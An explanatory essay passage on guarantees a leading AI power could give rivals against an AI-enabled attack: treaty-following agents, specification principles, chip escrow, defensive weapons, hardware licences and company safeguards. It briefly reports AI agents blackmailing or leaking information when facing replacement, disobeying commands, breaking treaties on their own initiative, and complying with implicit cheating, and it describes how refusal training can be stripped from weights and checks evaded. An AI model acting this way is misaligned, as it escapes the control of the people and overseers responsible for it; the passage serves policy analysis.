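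Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that without such a restraint, AI agents would make treaty violations more likely. Agents would lack the scruples that stop some people from carrying out a betrayal, would be less likely to leak, and would have no careers to lose or foreign sanctions to fear. In experiments the article cites, people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to get them to cheat without spelling it out, and machines complied with such requests much more often than human agents did. Agents would also make an honest government harder to believe, because an agent might break a treaty on its own initiative if it calculated that its government would benefit, and foreigners would find it hard to tell whether the government had ordered it.

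An army that followed treaties would keep its state's promise even if the leader had replaced every officer, so the idea addresses the rival's fear. But most treaties let a state withdraw, and American presidents do so without asking Congress. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how a treaty for AI agents should handle withdrawal. A treaty with no exit would reassure a rival most, but few governments would sign it.

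A pledge of restraint also has to allow self-defence, so the agent must judge whether its own state has been attacked or is about to be. It would rely on its government for the information, so a pretext that would persuade voters might also persuade the agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that even without deliberate deception, a model trained to be too agreeable might assume very unlikely facts because they suit its government. A leader could also divide an illegal attack among many agents, each of which might conclude that its own part was legal.

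### Reliability, retraining and successors

AI systems' legal skill is uneven. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. The briefs earned average to superior scores, but the judges found the legal analysis weak. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested AI models on the rules of the standard American legal citation manual and concluded that law-following AI was not yet technologically ready. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) still treats the idea as a research agenda.

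AI models have improved quickly, and giving them legal skill may be easier than getting them to follow the law. A model can know a rule and still break it, and Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. They also cite tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goal, often disobeying direct commands.

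Patell and Guest suggest using model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has promised in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into the specifications of American systems, which would have some value as a signal even if the principle were easy to get round. The government could also publish the procedure for changing a specification, audit any removal of the principle, and limit who may use a version without it. A later government would then have to drop the principle publicly or break its own rules.

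However, a promise in a model's specification lasts only as long as the training behind it. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, and a government that used the model for war would probably hold them. To trust the promise, the rival would have to know that no altered copy existed and that no secret data centre was training another model.

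*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a partial answer. Countries could agree on specifications that, for example, forbid a model to carry out military first strikes. Inspectors could then repeat part of the model's training to confirm that the developer had used the agreed text. This could be cheap enough to be worth trying, although current tests can't establish what a model is inclined to do, particularly if its owner wants to mislead the testers. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare their legal judgements with those of an independent AI, though an agent that never connected would escape the check.

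AI systems already help build their successors, so a model that refuses to attack might help build one that would. To prevent this, each model would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same restraint. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and possibly dangerous. Engineers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a method that made respect for sovereignty permanent could also make a mistaken or malicious goal permanent.

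Refusal also doesn't cover inventions. An AI that would never take part in an attack might still discover a material or manufacturing method that people or simpler machines could use to make a decisive weapon. A guarantee that covered such discoveries would rule out much useful science.

### Escrow

Other proposals place the guarantee where the leader can't easily reach it. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise not to attack a rival. If the property had to be returned by a set date, a hostile US government could wait to get it back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could permanently keep a large number of them in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked the rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

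In the illustrative model, with weakened checks and the original prize of 10, the leader's total from breaking her promise is 6.5, so losing the chips would deter her if they were worth more than that to her. With a prize of 50, they would have to be worth more than 42.5. If she also had an even chance of recapturing them intact, that threshold would double to 85. A host that destroyed the chips at the first sign of an attack would remove most of that chance, because she would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

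The deposit could also lose value. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Even then, the country would bear the loss, and a leader who expected to gain personally from the attack might accept it.

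A rival could check an escrow more easily than most guarantees, since the host could let it count the chips. But the rival would also have to know how many chips the United States had elsewhere.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack, for instance by firing only after detecting aggression. Patell and Guest point out that governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, so locking a weapon credibly is possible. But those locks stop individuals from using a weapon without authority and don't restrain the government as a whole.

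Active shields would reassure a rival only if the rival were confident that the limits on them were real, that the leading state couldn't remove those limits, and that it wasn't building unrestricted replacements. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the leading state's arsenal and be impossible for either side to fool. The leading state would have an incentive to fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the rival would have one to hide a real attack.

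A weapon with a simpler limit would be harder to fool. A missile that disabled itself inside a rival's airspace would need to determine only its location, not who had started the war. Rivals could also agree on such a rule more easily, but it would not restrict cyberattacks.

Defensive weapons can also be threatening. A shield that stopped every nuclear missile would let its owner attack with other weapons without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 treaty partly for this reason. A leading state that wanted to reassure a nuclear rival might have to limit its defences as well as its offensive weapons.

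### Automatic penalties and hardware limits

A system could also punish a first strike automatically, for example by cutting the power to important military data centres. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a precedent. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. Iran could not stop them, but a leading state could look for a way to disable its penalty before it attacked. It would also worry that a rival might trigger the penalty with false evidence.

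Limits could also be built into the chips that AI runs on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes several, including chips that report their location, chips that work only with a licence, and limits on joining chips into large clusters. American policy makers have looked at location checks mainly as a way to stop smuggling. But if a neutral body issued licences that expired every few weeks, a state that broke its promise would soon lose much of its computing power without anyone having to seize its chips.

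More flexible versions could stop an AI from acquiring particular dangerous abilities, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. If it worked, the leading state's promise of restraint would matter less, because the state would lack the advantage it was promising not to use.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed such rules, and that China, which is behind, gains if everyone else slows down. This is a serious objection to a mutual limit that inspectors couldn't check, but a weaker one to escrow or a limit on first strikes, which the United States might adopt alone to avoid being attacked. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United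 States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

Still, they think the United States is very unlikely today to surrender so much of its sovereignty, and they are not sure it should. If a government showed it could bind itself, rivals might also threaten war to demand promises unrelated to their survival.

### AI companies and outside reviewers

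The companies that build military AI are a possible new check, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested how strong that check was. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 28 February, after the company refused to drop its safeguards, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

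OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon went ahead on OpenAI's terms. Ryan points out that outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards in that agreement work, because the deployment is classified. Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government was unlawfully punishing it for protected speech. Its complaint also claimed the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran that began on the day of the ban.

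A company's refusal is a weak check if another company will take the contract. If five companies could supply what a government wanted, and each independently had a 60 percent chance of refusing to help with a betrayal, all five would refuse only about 8 percent of the time. The government could also use models whose weights anyone can download.

The government's side also has a democratic argument. Voters choose the president but can't remove a company's chief executive, so a company that could veto a lawful military operation would have a power nobody elected it to hold. Defenders of civilian control of the military make the same argument about generals. The argument is weaker when the government wants to use AI against the voters themselves, and Anthropic's safeguard against domestic surveillance dealt with that case.

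Outside reviewers could make such safeguards harder to ignore. Ryan proposes that independent technical reviewers with security clearances check the safeguards in classified deployments, and that public reports list which safeguards each contract includes or waives. Good reviewers might also discover that someone had built a secret loyalty into a model, which would protect Americans and, indirectly, foreigners.

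A rival could read the public reports, but it would have little reason to rely on American reviewers who could not show it their evidence. It might trust reviewers from a neutral country more.

### Which measures would reassure a rival

| Measure | Does it bind a leader who needs no human help? | Can a rival check it? | Would the leading state accept it? | Whom it mainly reassures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
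| Human crews or approval | Only while the government keeps the rule | Crews yes, approval no | Perhaps, at a cost in speed | Citizens |
| Keys shared at home | Yes, if nobody can remove the locks | Hardly | Possibly | Citizens, and a rival somewhat |
| Consent law, less secrecy | Only if the machines obey the law | The text, not compliance | Presidents would resist | Citizens |
| Law-following AI | Yes, if reliable | Not yet | Possibly | Citizens |
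| Treaty-following AI, sovereignty in specifications | Yes, if reliable and unaltered | Not yet | The words yes, permanent limits no | A rival |
| Chips in escrow abroad | Yes, if the loss is large enough | Largely | Unlikely in large amounts | A rival |
| Defensive-only weapons | Yes, if nobody can fool or replace them | Very hard | Unlikely | A rival |
| Hardware limits | Yes, if outsiders hold the licences | Partly | Unlikely unless mutual | A rival |
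| Company safeguards and outside reviewers | Not if the government can change supplier | Only what they publish | Reviewers perhaps, vetoes no | Citizens |

Measures that protect citizens still matter to a rival, because they help keep voters and legislators able to object to an attack. But they help the rival only if those voters and legislators would object.

Patell and Guest expect that any one of the measures they consider practical now would be inadequate, but that several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain. In the earlier example, a rival is 80 percent sure that AI can confer a decisive advantage, 60 percent sure that the United States would gain it, and 90 percent sure that the United States would then use it. The overall chance of subjugation is 43 percent, and the rival attacks if it is above 30 percent. Three measures that each had an independent 15 percent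 chance of preventing the betrayal would cut the 90 percent to about 55 percent and the overall chance to about 27 percent, so the rival would wait.

The measures would tend to fail together, because a leader who could retrain her machines could probably also ignore a law and dismiss the auditors. A measure that someone else controls, such as chips held abroad, adds more protection because it doesn't depend on her.

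The measures would also have to be ready in time. The leading state has the most reason to accept limits while a rival can still hurt it, which is also when the rival is deciding whether to attack. Governments could write a sovereignty principle into specifications or change the secrecy rules within months. Reliable treaty-following agents and trustworthy hardware don't exist yet, and a rival would have to decide whether to wait for them.
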